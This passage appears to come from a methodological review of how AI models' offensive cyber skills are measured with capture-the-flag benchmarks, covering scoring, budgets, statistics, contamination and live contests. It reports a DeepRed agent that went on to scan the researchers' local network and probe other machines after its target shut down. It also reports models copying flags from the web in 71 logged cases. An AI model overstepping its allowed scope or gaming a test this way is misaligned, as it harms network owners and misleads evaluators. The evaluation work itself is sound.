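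The remaining tests require more than a crash or a competition flag. In most of them, the model has to turn a flaw in real software, such as the Firefox or Chrome browser, into a working exploit. Scores on one of these tests are already close to the maximum. Anthropic gave each model 250 attempts to exploit flaws in part of an older version of Firefox, with some of the browser's protections removed. Opus 5 produced a full exploit in 52% of attempts, Mythos 5 in 88% and Mythos 5.1 in 98%. Mythos 5.1 scored lower on other tests. On ExploitBench, which uses flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, it reached full control in 222 of 410 runs. In a test where it had to find its own flaws in open-source software and then exploit them, it earned the top grade on 17 of roughly 830 targets.

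### What a saturated benchmark is still good for

A benchmark is saturated only for the models that score near its maximum. *Evaluating Context Segmentation in Locally Deployable SLMs for Cybersecurity CTF Tasks* (2026), for example, still used InterCode-CTF to test small models that can run on local computers. For models like these, exercises written for school pupils can be hard enough to show which set-up works better.

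A low score on a saturated benchmark is informative. If leading models solve nearly every challenge and a new model fails half, the new model probably lacks some of the skills, since the challenges clearly work and are within reach of current AI. Before drawing that conclusion, the tester should check that the model did not refuse and that the scaffold worked. A simple way to check the scaffold is to run a strong model through it. If that model also fails, the problem is probably in the test setup.

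Narrow tasks can also help testers track how quickly capabilities spread. AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download) from June 2026, performed about as well on AISI's narrow tasks as Opus 4.6, which came out in February. The tasks could show this gap of about four months even though newer closed models already scored near the maximum.

Saturated benchmarks are much less useful for comparing the strongest models. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview both scored 100% on the 35 Cybench challenges that Anthropic ran, but in AISI's simulated attack on a company's network, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps and Opus 4.6 completed 16.

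A full score also doesn't show how much harder the challenges could have been before the model failed. Anthropic's card for Opus 4.6 groups Cybench with its private challenges and counts a challenge as solved if any of 30 attempts succeeded. The model solved all 13 web challenges, all 6 in reverse engineering, 16 of 18 in cryptography, and 5 of 7 in binary exploitation. Since it had solved every Cybench challenge it attempted, the four failures must have come from the private challenges. Cybench, which has two binary exploitation challenges, no longer showed the model's limits, but a few harder challenges did.

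The ceiling can be lower than 100%. If ten of InterCode-CTF's 100 challenges are faulty, a model that solves 90 may have solved all the solvable ones, in which case the remaining 10% is not a sign of weakness.

When scores on a benchmark approach the ceiling, testers can keep using it by making the conditions harder. AISI still limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task when it estimates their time horizons, the length of task they complete at a given success rate. Even so, a newer version of Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and on the sixth once AISI removed the limit. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon. AISI acknowledges that the limit understates what the models can do, but keeps it so that new results remain comparable with old ones. The scores therefore measure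 what a model can do with a small number of tokens, while a well-funded attacker could pay for far more.

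## Running the test and calculating the score

A token limit is one of many settings that can change a score even when the model stays the same. To interpret a claim such as "90% of the challenges", a reader needs to know which version of the model the tester ran, whether its safeguards were on and how often it refused. The score also depends on the scaffold, the tools, any hints or internet access, the limits on steps, tokens, time and money, and the number of attempts. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) ran 16 models on Cybench and concluded that a model's name alone does not identify a result.

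### Safeguards, refusals and versions

Kassianik and colleagues gave most models three attempts at each of 39 Cybench challenges, or 117 attempts per model. Claude Fable 5 scored 0% because it refused every attempt before using any tools. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106 attempts and solved the other 11, for a score of 9.4%. When the team repeated the test after the team's account had passed an OpenAI verification check, Sol scored 87.2%.

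Verification may not explain the whole increase, because the two runs took place on different dates and OpenAI may have changed its systems in between. A related model, GPT-5.6 Luna, fell from 79.5% to 72.6% over the same period.

Leaving refusals out of the calculation would not solve the problem. Sol would have scored 100% in the first run, even though it failed about 13% of attempts in the later one. Kassianik and colleagues counted refusals as failures and reported the number of refusals beside each score, so readers can see how many failures were refusals rather than unsuccessful attempts.

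Testers can leave a model's safeguards on to estimate what an ordinary user could get from it, or turn them off to estimate what it could do for someone who found a way around them. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports tests with the cyber safeguards off, and warns that the results do not reflect how the models perform in public use.

One model name can also cover several versions. AISI tested two versions of Claude Mythos Preview and reports that the newer one was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated networks.

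The same version of a model can behave differently depending on how the tester configures it. In *Towards Effective Offensive Security LLM Agents*, Shao, Rani and colleagues (2026) varied three common settings on 50 challenges from NYU CTF Bench. One setting, top-p, controls how many of the less likely tokens the model may choose from. Claude 4 Sonnet solved 38 challenges when top-p imposed no restriction and about 32 to 34 when top-p was more restrictive. GPT-4.1 solved 20 with each response limited to 4,096 tokens, but only 10 with a limit of 8,192. The models attempted each challenge once, so chance could account for the smaller differences.

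### Scaffolds, tools and hints

*Systematic Capability Benchmarking of Frontier Large Language Models for Offensive Cyber Tasks* (2026) compared ten models from seven providers on all 200 challenges in NYU CTF Bench. It also compared two environments: Ubuntu, a general-purpose version of Linux, and Kali, a version for security testing with more than 100 tools already installed. Kali raised the score by 9.5 percentage points, equivalent to 19 more challenges.

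The gain from using Kali instead of Ubuntu is larger than the gap between the two best models, Claude 4.5 Opus at 59% and Gemini 3 Pro at 52%. If the gain were the same for both, a tester who ran Gemini 3 Pro in Kali and Claude 4.5 Opus in Ubuntu would have ranked Gemini higher. Extra advice was less useful than extra tools. In the well-equipped Kali environment, automatically written prompts and tips about each category of challenge often lowered the score.

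The same tool can help one model and hinder another. When Zhang and colleagues switched to a more flexible command line, which could keep interactive programs running, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained one solve but GPT-4o lost three. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the command line gave the models more options but was harder to use. The differences are only a few challenges, so they are weak evidence about either model.

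It is also hard to say which scaffold is best. D-CIPHER and EnIGMA, scaffolds built and tested by different groups, scored 19.0% and 13.5% on NYU CTF Bench. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) compares these published scores and attributes the difference to D-CIPHER's division of the work among three agents. But when *CTFusion* (2026) ran both scaffolds with the same three models, EnIGMA scored higher with every model, by between 1.7 and 5 points. Some other difference between the original tests may therefore explain D-CIPHER's lead.

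Internet access lets a model look up documentation, but the model may also find the answer. Al-Kaswan and colleagues allowed web searches in their benchmark, DeepRed, but removed results that contained the flag or linked to known writeups. Testers also restrict network access to keep a model away from other computers. In one DeepRed run, the target machine shut down but the agent kept going, and the researchers stopped it after finding it scanning their local network and probing other computers.

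### Limits on tokens, steps and money

An attempt that runs out of budget scores the same as one in which the model made no progress. To find out how many attempts failed because the budget ran out, Kassianik and colleagues reviewed the records of completed attempts and counted only the flags each model had found before spending $0.80.

| Model | First $0.80 of each attempt | Full budget |
|---|---|---|
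| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 94.0% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 76.1% | 86.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% | 74.4% |

The lower limit makes Claude Opus 4.8 look much weaker but hardly affects GPT-5.5. A limit on steps would hurt DeepSeek v4 Flash, which is cheap to run but used its tools about 145 times per attempt, compared with 21 for GPT-5.5, and was still finding flags after more than 800 uses. A limit of 50 tool uses would have made little difference to most other models.

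AISI and Irregular, a company that tests models' cyber abilities, tried much higher token limits on their private challenges. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. Each doubling of the limit raised the share of tasks solved by roughly the same number of percentage points. Going from 25 million tokens to 50 million therefore helps about as much as going from 1 million to 2 million, but uses up to 25 times as many extra tokens.

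At the 50-million limit, an attempt cost AISI about $10 on average and always less than $60. Irregular proposes reporting the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If ten attempts cost $10 each and two succeed, the cost per success is $50. The cost per success is high when the limit is too low for the model to finish. It falls as the limit is raised, but eventually increases again because the extra money goes to attempts that have already gone wrong.

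A tester can spend the same number of tokens on one long attempt or several short ones. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) found that splitting the budget helped least on tasks such as CTF challenges, where the environment keeps its state from one step to the next. They recommend publishing a curve of scores at different budgets. If the curve is still rising at the highest budget, the final score understates what the model can do.

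### What counts as a solve and as a failure

Every tester compares a string with the stored flag, but scoring rules differ. Zhang and colleagues also counted a challenge as solved if the flag appeared in the output of one of the model's commands, even if the model never submitted it. Kassianik and colleagues allowed three submissions per attempt and accepted any answer that contained the flag, regardless of capitalization. McFadyen and colleagues allowed up to 999 submissions in their main experiment, which used tasks outside cybersecurity. In half of the runs, they told the model after each submission whether it was correct.

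Testers also have to decide how to handle attempts disrupted by technical problems. In Kassianik and colleagues' tests, six attempts by MiniMax M3 failed because of errors in the connection to the model. The team counted them as failures because a real user would have faced the same errors. This gave a score of 76.5%, and excluding the six attempts would have raised it to about 81%. McFadyen and colleagues instead repeated any attempt in which a single response from the model took more than 90 minutes.

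The score also depends on how many challenges the tester divides by. *CyberEvolver* (2026) could start only 192 of the 200 challenges in NYU CTF Bench. A model that solves 118 scores 59% if the tester counts all 200, and 61.5% if the tester counts only those that started.

### One attempt or several

Pass@1 is the probability that a single attempt succeeds, and pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts does. If a model solves a challenge in 2 of 10 attempts, its estimated pass@1 is 20%.

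To estimate pass@5, imagine picking five of the ten recorded attempts at random. There are 252 ways to pick five from ten, and 56 ways to pick five from the eight failures. The other 196 selections include at least one success, so the estimate is 196 ÷ 252, or about 78%. For c successes in n attempts, the general formula is:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If there are fewer than k failures, every selection includes a success, so the estimate is 100%.

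The formula comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which also shows that a simpler method is biased. The simpler method treats the measured failure rate as the true one. If 80% of attempts fail, it puts the probability of five failures in a row at 0.8⁵, which makes pass@5 67%. But the measured rate is only an estimate, and this method's errors do not cancel out. Suppose the true success rate is 20%, and one tester measures 10% while another measures 30%. The simpler method gives them 41% and 83% for pass@5, which average 62%, below the true value of 67%. The formula above can also be well off for a single challenge, but its errors average out over repeated tests.

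Pass@1 measures how reliably the model succeeds in a single attempt, while pass@k measures how likely it is to succeed at least once in k attempts. Pass@k is more relevant to an attacker who can retry easily and can tell when an attempt has worked. If a failed attempt would alert the defenders, pass@1 is the better guide.

A reader cannot work out pass@5 for a whole benchmark from its average pass@1. A model that always solves half of the challenges and never solves the rest has a pass@1 of 50%, and so does a model with a 50% chance on every challenge. With five attempts, the first model still solves half, while the second solves about 97%. A tester therefore has to calculate pass@k for each challenge and then take the average.

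The attempts also have to be independent. If the model keeps notes from one attempt to the next, or an attempt damages the server for later ones, the formula no longer applies. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) criticises programming researchers who apply the formula to separate checks on a single piece of code as if each check were a new attempt. Several submissions within one CTF attempt are not independent either, because the model can learn from a wrong answer. Kassianik and colleagues therefore describe their results as pass@1 even though they allowed three submissions.

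### How much a score could change by chance

Suppose a model solves 28 of 40 challenges, or 70%. If the 40 are a random sample from a large collection of similar challenges, another 40 would probably give a somewhat different score. Researchers estimate this uncertainty with a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the model's success rate on the whole collection in about 95% of samples.

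The simplest version uses the standard error:

√(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 40) = 0.072

Going 1.96 standard errors either side of 70% gives a range of 56% to 84%. This approximation is unreliable for scores near 0% or 100%. If a model solves all 40 challenges, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that the score has no uncertainty.

The Wilson interval avoids this problem. With p as the observed score, n as the number of challenges and z = 1.96, it is:

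(p + z² ÷ 2n ± z√(p(1 − p) ÷ n + z² ÷ 4n²)) ÷ (1 + z² ÷ n)

A model that solves 28 of 40 challenges scores 70%, with a 95% Wilson confidence interval of about 55% to 82%. If it solves 140 of 200, the score is still 70%, but the interval narrows to about 63% to 76%. For a model that solves 40 of 40, the interval is about 91% to 100%.

Running each challenge many times gives a more precise success rate on those 40 but, unlike adding challenges, doesn't reduce the chance that the set is unusually easy or hard for the model. Treating Kassianik and colleagues' 117 attempts as 117 separate challenges would therefore make the interval too narrow. To avoid this, the team used bootstrapping, in which a program repeatedly draws a set of challenges at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and recalculates the result. Claude Opus 4.8's gain of 18.8 points from the larger budget had a 95% interval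 of about 10 to 29 points.

When two models attempt the same challenges, the tester should look at the challenges that only one of them solved. Suppose one model solves 28 of 40 and another solves 22. The first model may have solved the same 22 as the second, plus six more. Two equally good models would produce a split that lopsided only about 3% of the time. But the same totals could come from 12 challenges that only the first model solved and 6 that only the second solved. Equally good models would differ by at least that much about 24% of the time.

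These calculations measure only the effect of chance, so they can't correct for shortcuts or for a benchmark whose challenges are unlike the ones the reader cares about.

### Partial credit

If only the flag is scored, a model that finds the weakness but fails to exploit it gets no credit. Cybench gives such a model partial credit through subtasks, which are questions about the stages leading to the flag. Each model gets a limited number of steps and one answer per question, and the answer to the last question is always the flag.

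Testing a model with and without the guiding questions produces three scores. Unguided performance is the share of challenges the model solves without the questions. Subtask-guided performance is the share in which it finds the flag after working through them. Subtask performance is the average share of questions it answers correctly. In one run on a challenge with five questions, GPT-4o failed to identify the file with the flaw in the one-time code but answered the other four correctly, including the one whose answer was the flag. It therefore scored 1 for subtask-guided performance and 0.8 for subtask performance.

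| Model | Unguided | Subtask-guided | Subtask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.5% | 15.0% | 43.9% |
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 17.5% | 28.7% |
| OpenAI o1-preview | 10.0% | 10.0% | 46.8% |

Each of these models scored highest on one measure among the eight models that Zhang and colleagues tested. A developer could truthfully report o1-preview's score as either 10% or 47%, so readers need to know which measure the developer used.

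DeepRed also gives partial credit, but without asking the model any questions. Al-Kaswan and colleagues used public writeups to divide each of ten challenges into checkpoints, such as recovering a password or gaining control of an account. They ran ten models three times on each challenge, with a limit of 60 steps. The best model, GPT-5.1 Codex Max, completed an average of 35% of the checkpoints. The next best completed 22% and the weakest 5%.

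A score of 35% on DeepRed doesn't mean the model solved 35% of the challenges. In preliminary tests, no model obtained the final flag in any of the ten challenges, even though the team had chosen ones of low to moderate difficulty. The team also excluded models above a certain price to keep costs down, so the results don't show the limits of AI at the time.

At first, a person took several hours to read the record of one attempt, and later up to an hour. The team therefore had one language model summarise each record and another mark the checkpoints. They compared the results with human marking using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa averaged 0.78 between pairs of people and reached 0.72 between people and the best combination of models. But whenever Grok 4.1 Fast wrote the summaries, kappa fell below zero, probably because the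 summaries had lost or distorted the evidence.

Checkpoints are based on a writeup, so they are less reliable if it skips a step or describes only one of several routes to the flag. Al-Kaswan and colleagues found no other routes in the attempts they read, but a stronger model might take one and miss checkpoints it did not need.

Partial credit can also reverse a ranking. Shao, Rani and colleagues had a model compare each attempt with an expert's solution on six qualities, including efficiency and technical accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher than Gemini 2.5 Flash on this measure, although Pro solved 24 challenges and Flash solved 32. The team describes Flash's methods as less systematic, but an attacker who only wants to get in would still prefer Flash because it solved more challenges.

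### Measuring difficulty in human time

Cybench's first-solve times predicted the 2024 models' results well. Without guidance, the models between them solved 73% of the challenges that had taken the first human team 11 minutes or less, and none of the slower ones.

First-solve time comes from the fastest of hundreds or thousands of teams, and several people may have worked on the challenge together, so it can understate the time a typical expert would need. It can also overstate that time, because the team may have spent the first hours of the competition on other challenges. AISI's times are for individual experts, so an hour on Cybench is not equivalent to an hour on AISI's tasks.

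Human times also let researchers estimate a model's time horizon. The usual method is to fit a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near 100% on short tasks to near 0% on long ones. One way to write it is:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time an expert would need for the task, h is the value of t at which the model succeeds half the time, and b controls how steeply the success rate falls as t increases. A program finds the values of h and b that make the recorded successes and failures most likely.

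For a hypothetical model with an h of 64 minutes and a b of 1, each doubling of task length halves the odds of success.

| Expert time | Odds of success | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 16 minutes | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 32 minutes | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 64 minutes | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 128 minutes | 1 to 2 | 33% |

This model has a 50% time horizon of 64 minutes and an 80% time horizon of 16 minutes, so a reader needs to know which success rate the tester used. If b were 2, the success rate would fall more steeply and the 80% horizon would be 32 minutes, but the 50% horizon would not change.

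AISI uses the 80% horizon and limits each task to 2.5 million tokens. For example, it estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, provided the tasks resembled those in AISI's collection.

### How fast the horizon is growing

AISI measured progress by fitting an exponential curve to the horizons of the best models at each date. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it put the figure at 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. Over a year, the horizon would become 2.8 times as long at the first rate and 5.9 times as long at the second.

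The February estimate does not depend on any one model. When AISI left out each model in turn, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Results from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks since late 2024. *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*, an independent research note that applied METR's method to five cyber benchmarks, estimated about five months. These estimates cover different tasks and periods, so the agreement is only approximate.

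Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than the trend predicted, but AISI could not tell by how much. Without failures, a logistic curve can't show where success begins to fall. If a model solves every task up to 12 hours, a curve with an h of 100 hours fits the results well, and one with an h of 1,000 hours fits even better, so the results set only a minimum for the horizon.

AISI's collection was close to this situation because both models solved nearly all of its longest tasks. The upper end of the uncertainty range was therefore very high, even with the token limit. AISI said it was unclear whether the two models were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

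The token limit affects the trend in time horizons as well as the individual horizons. Longer tasks generally need more tokens, so a fixed limit cuts them off first. Newer models also make better use of extra tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that, for models from the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million. That difference would shorten a doubling time of five months to about three.

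For this later analysis, AISI used a penalised logistic fit, which discourages extreme values and so can give a finite answer even when a model rarely fails. AISI estimated that the larger budget raised the best models' 80% horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. The longest task in its earlier analysis was 12 hours, so the 14-hour estimate probably extrapolates beyond the tasks the models attempted.

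## Checking whether the model had seen the answers before

Testers use pass rates and time horizons to estimate what a model can work out for itself. If a challenge or its solution was in the model's training data, which researchers call contamination, the model may only have to recall the answer.

### How solutions get into training data

Developers train language models on huge collections of web pages and public code, which can easily include old competition challenges. Players post writeups of their solutions on personal blogs, on the code-sharing site GitHub and on CTFtime, a site that lists and ranks competitions. Some researchers also deliberately use writeups to train models to hack.

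A public software package contains all the flags in NYU CTF Bench, whose newest challenges are from 2023. According to *CTFusion*, the training data of GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash extends into 2024 or 2025. All three models could therefore have seen the solutions, but outsiders can't inspect the training data to check.

A model can remember different parts of a solution. In the earlier worked example, the flag was `flag{owl}` and the key was 42. A model that remembers the flag can submit it without opening the file. If the tester changes the flag to `flag{elk}` but keeps the key, the old flag no longer works, but a model that remembers the key still succeeds immediately. If the tester also changes the key, a model that remembers the method can still succeed by trying all 256 keys.

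Changing the flag therefore doesn't stop a model from repeating remembered steps. Remembering a method isn't always a problem, since human players learn from writeups too, and a model that has learned to try every key can do so on challenges it has never seen. But a hard challenge often depends on one or two observations that took the first solvers hours to make. A model that has read about them can skip that work, so its success is poor evidence that it could make similar observations in an unfamiliar program.

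Researchers have built statistical tools to detect whether a model has memorised a benchmark. Milner and colleagues point out that these tools rely on patterns across the whole benchmark and can't show whether the model remembered a particular solution.

### The same models on old and live challenges

Another way to look for contamination is to test models on challenges that have no published solutions yet. *CTFusion* did this by entering three models in five online competitions in July and August 2025.

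In a live competition, giving each model its own account would add fake teams to the scoreboard, but models sharing one account would see which challenges the others had already solved. The CTFusion software therefore sits between the models and the competition website. It keeps a separate record for each model, sends the organisers only the first correct flag for each challenge, and checks any later submissions itself.

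The team ran each model in two scaffolds, EnIGMA and D-CIPHER, and allowed three attempts per challenge at up to about $3 each. It then compared the results with those on 180 challenges from NYU CTF Bench. The percentages imply 176 live challenges.

| Model | Scaffold | Live challenges | Old NYU challenges |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | EnIGMA | 9.7% | 19.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | D-CIPHER | 5.1% | 14.4% |
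| Gemini 2.5 Flash | EnIGMA | 6.8% | 17.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | D-CIPHER | 5.7% | 12.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | EnIGMA | 5.1% | 12.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | D-CIPHER | 5.1% | 10.6% |
| Average | | 6.3% | 14.4% |

Every combination of model and scaffold scored at least twice as high on the old challenges. When scores were averaged over the two scaffolds, the three models ranked in the same order on both sets, so the old challenges may still have been useful for comparing them. Three models are too few to show that this holds in general.

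The team also gave D-CIPHER a web search tool and told it to begin every challenge with a search. Its average score on the old challenges rose from 12.59% to 24.07%. The logs contained 71 cases of what the team called cheating. In 63 of them the model copied the flag from a website or another outside source, and in 8 it followed a writeup. The rise is equivalent to 62 extra solves, so looking up answers could account for all of it. This experiment confirms that the solutions were easy to find online, but it doesn't measure what the models remembered from training.

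### How much of the gap is due to difficulty

The live challenges may have been harder. To check, *CTFusion* compared the competitions' CTFtime weights, which are based on who took part, how they placed and how users voted. The live competitions averaged 39.6 and the NYU ones 31.6. The team considers the two groups broadly comparable, with the live competitions somewhat harder.

However, the weights are a poor guide to how hard a model will find the challenges. In the NYU set, models succeeded in 6.5% of attempts at qualifier challenges but only 3.4% of attempts at finals challenges, even though the average weights were almost the same, at about 32 and 31. If success rates can differ by nearly a factor of two between rounds with similar average weights, difficulty could also explain much of the gap between the old and live challenges. Qualifiers attract more players and probably more writeups,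 though, so contamination may also have contributed to the difference between rounds.

In another experiment, the team told models running in D-CIPHER to rely only on their own reasoning and not to use "any pre-trained knowledge". The average score of GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on the NYU challenges fell from 13.6% to 9.7%. The same two models had averaged 5.4% on the live challenges in that scaffold, so the instruction removed nearly half the gap between the two sets of challenges.

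Contamination probably raised the scores on the old challenges, but the evidence is consistent with anything from a small effect to most of the gap. Half is not a reliable estimate because a model can't erase what it has learned, the instruction may also have discouraged it from using general security knowledge, and the drop was only 14 solves out of 360. The team calls its analysis suggestive rather than conclusive.

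### Rewriting a challenge but keeping its flaw

Comparing a model's results on two versions of the same challenge avoids some of this uncertainty. *Capture the Flags* (Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that rewrites a challenge's program without changing what the program does. The tool runs the original solution on every version to confirm that it still works.

The team chose 16 challenges written in Python, 14 from InterCode-CTF and 2 from Cybench. The tool turned each one into a family of 24 versions, including the original. It could replace names in the program, add misleading comments, or insert loops, conditions and functions that had no effect on the result. It could also combine these changes or apply an obfuscator, a program that makes code hard to read by encrypting and compressing its text.

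The team tested nine models, including Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek V3.2. It ran four of them a second time with more reasoning, which made little difference. Each of the 13 configurations attempted every version five times, with a limit of 200,000 tokens per attempt.

| Change to the program | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 98.0% |
| New names | 97.3% |
| Added comments | 97.0% |
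| Added conditions | 95.1% |
| Added functions | 94.3% |
| Added loops | 88.5% |
| All four additions | 64.0% |
| All four additions and new names | 55.7% |
| Obfuscation | 28.4% |

New names hardly lowered the models' scores, which is some evidence that the models did not rely on recognising the exact text of a familiar program. But they still received the original description of the challenge, which they might recognise. A remembered method also works on every version of a challenge, as does a remembered flag unless the tester changes it.

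The large drops aren't evidence of memorisation either. Nearly 98% of all failures happened because the model reached the token limit, and about 1% because it submitted three wrong flags. When the tool combined all four additions, the models made almost twice as many tool calls as on the originals, mostly to search for the important parts of the program. In one failed attempt at an obfuscated challenge, DeepSeek V3.2 recognised that the code was compressed but made a mistake in its unpacking program. By the time it had a working version, it had used too much of its budget to finish.

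The choice of challenges also limits what the results show. Honarvar and colleagues selected challenges that earlier models could solve reliably, since making an unsolved challenge harder would reveal little. Three of the challenges only require the model to run the supplied program, which works no matter how scrambled the code is. Remembering a writeup would help most on hard challenges, which the study did not include.

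### Entering models in human competitions

Live competitions also let evaluators compare a model with people attempting the same challenges at the same time. Anthropic entered Claude in seven competitions in 2025.

| Competition | Month | Challenges solved | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regional cyber defence qualifier | February | Not applicable | 10th of 28 |
| picoCTF | March | 32 of 41 | 297th of 10,460 |
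| Hack The Box AI vs Human | March | 19 of 20 | 30th of 161 |
| Regional cyber defence final | March | Not applicable | 6th of 9 |
| PlaidCTF | April | 0 | None given |
| DEF CON qualifier | April | 0 | None given |
| Airbnb | June | 15 of 30 | 39th of about 180 |

In the two defence competitions, college teams kept a network running while human attackers tried to break in. Claude had some advantages. The attackers targeted it less aggressively in the qualifier, and it did not have to protect physical devices such as security cameras in the final.

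When challenges are unfamiliar, human results help a reader tell whether a model missed easy ones or hard ones. Claude solved nothing at PlaidCTF, but about 70% of the teams that entered also solved nothing. No other AI team solved the one challenge Claude missed in the Hack The Box contest, and only about 14% of human teams did.

A rank depends on timing as well as skill, though. At the Airbnb competition, Claude solved 13 challenges in the first hour and was in 4th place. It solved only two more over the next two days and finished 39th. In the Hack The Box contest, where speed affected the rankings, the researcher running Claude was moving house and started it 32 minutes late. Anthropic calculated that an on-time start would have put it 22nd overall and first among the eight AI teams.

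The ranking doesn't compare one model with one person, because Anthropic ran several copies of Claude at once on different challenges, while each Airbnb team could have at most five people. This makes it harder to say what counts as a team. An operator can add copies far more easily than a human team can recruit experts, and an attacker would have the same advantage.

Even the number of competitors can be unclear. At picoCTF, Claude ranked in the top 3% of all registered teams but only the top 5% of teams that solved anything. For the Hack The Box contest, The Decoder's *AI agents outperform human teams in hacking competitions* lists roughly 150 human teams, while *Skill or Shortcut?* (Kearns, Jones and colleagues, 2026) lists 403. A team in 21st place would be in the top 13% by Anthropic's count of 161 teams, but close to the top 5% if there were 403.

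### Hack The Box's comparison

Hack The Box, a company that runs competitions and sells security training, published a larger comparison, *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025*, in March 2026. It uses results from NeuroGrid, a 72-hour contest with 36 challenges held in November 2025. It covers 120 teams that used AI agents and 958 human-only teams, counting only teams that attempted at least one challenge. People supervised the agents, so the results describe humans working with AI rather than AI alone.

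AI teams had a headline solve rate 3.2 times that of human teams. Among teams that solved at least one challenge, the average solve rate was 27% for AI teams and 16% for human teams, a ratio of 1.7. The ratio is smaller partly because human teams were more likely to solve nothing, so leaving out those teams raises the human average more.

Hack The Box divided the AI teams' solve rate by the human teams' solve rate for each challenge and then averaged the ratios, which gives a lot of weight to challenges that few humans solved. Suppose AI teams solve one challenge 80% of the time and another 10% of the time, while human teams manage 40% and 1%. The ratios are 2 and 10, which average 6, but the AI teams' overall solve rate is 2.2 times the human teams' rate.

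The advantage was smaller among the strongest teams. In the top 5%, AI teams' solve rate was 1.69 times that of human teams, though AI teams were about four times as fast. The best human team solved all 36 challenges and the best AI team solved 32, but there were eight times as many human teams and so many more chances for one to be outstanding. Teams chose whether to use agents and were not assigned at random, so those that used them may have differed in skill or motivation, although Hack The Box calls the comparison controlled.

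### Human scoreboards now include AI

In 2026 it became much harder to find a competition that showed what people could do without AI. Kearns and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, which runs picoCTF, report that the contest's top 50 teams all solved every challenge that year, so speed alone decided their order. The median time to the first solve on hard challenges fell from about 40 minutes in 2024 and 2025 to 5 minutes in 2026. The researchers consider AI the most likely cause, though they have no direct record of which teams used it. They say the challenges were no easier than before, and they rejected leaked flags because leaks usually produce a burst of late solves by weaker teams, whereas these solves began as soon as the contest opened.

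Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026) is a first-hand account of another competition, BSidesSF. Sixteen teams solved every challenge, and the top ten had fully automated their work. The winners ran several models in parallel and used another model to pass useful discoveries between them. The writer, who placed 5th competing alone in 2025, estimated that the same performance without AI would have placed about 75th in 2026.

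An AI system's rank in such a contest is therefore partly a comparison with other AI systems. At Codegate in South Korea in July 2026, an AI entrant finished 18th in the final of the general division. But *해킹대회 첫 출전한 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람 넘기엔 아직* (유, 2026), a news report on the event, states that how teams combined several AI models was decisive in winning. Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team* found registered AI agents in 17 of the top 25 teams at the company's 2026 contest for businesses. The agents' accounts submitted only 4.2% of all flags, but players could also have used AI through their own accounts. The company acknowledges that the agents may not be why those teams did well.

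The challenges at picoCTF and BSidesSF were new, so models could not have helped teams by recalling the flags. Recent models can solve many easy and medium challenges they have not seen, and their high scores on public benchmarks can't all be due to memory.

Even when a challenge is new, a model may solve it with a method it remembers. Easy challenges are often small variations on old ones, according to Include Security. AI has had less success with some kinds of code-breaking that have few published writeups, which suggests that models still depend partly on having seen similar solutions.

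### Private, live or rewritten challenges

Private challenges are expensive to write and outsiders can't check them, but they are the easiest to use for tracking progress because a tester can give the same ones to each new model. They can become too easy even if nobody leaks the solutions. Kovacs (2026) reports in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that the first time AISI used its most difficult cyber range, a simulated network for testing attacks, OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra models beat it.

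Live competitions take testers less work because the organisers write the challenges. CTFtime listed 192 online competitions in the first eight months of 2025, though CTFusion could connect most easily to the 45 known to use the same website software. A competition usually lasts only a few days, which leaves little time for repeated attempts, so *CTFusion* gives no confidence intervals. A model released a month later can't take the same test under the same conditions, because players may already have published the solutions. It has to be compared with earlier models using scores on different challenges, which may not be equally difficult.

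The supply of live challenges may also shrink. kabir.au's *The CTF scene is dead* (2026), an essay by a former top competitor, argues that open online contests now reward whoever can pay for the most AI, and says PlaidCTF and some other leading contests have stopped running. OtterSec's *Announcing the Save CTFs Fund* adds that authors have less reason to write educational challenges if players will hand them straight to a model.

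Once the software exists, testers can easily produce rewritten challenges, compare them directly with the originals, and generate new versions when the old ones become public. But the underlying flaw stays the same, so a model can still use a published method to solve them. Heavy rewriting can also turn a test of finding flaws into a test of reading messy code within a token limit. Rewriting a public benchmark can show whether a score depends on familiar wording, but a new private or live challenge is a better test of whether the model can find a solution it hasn't read.

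## Checking whether the flag was captured by the intended route

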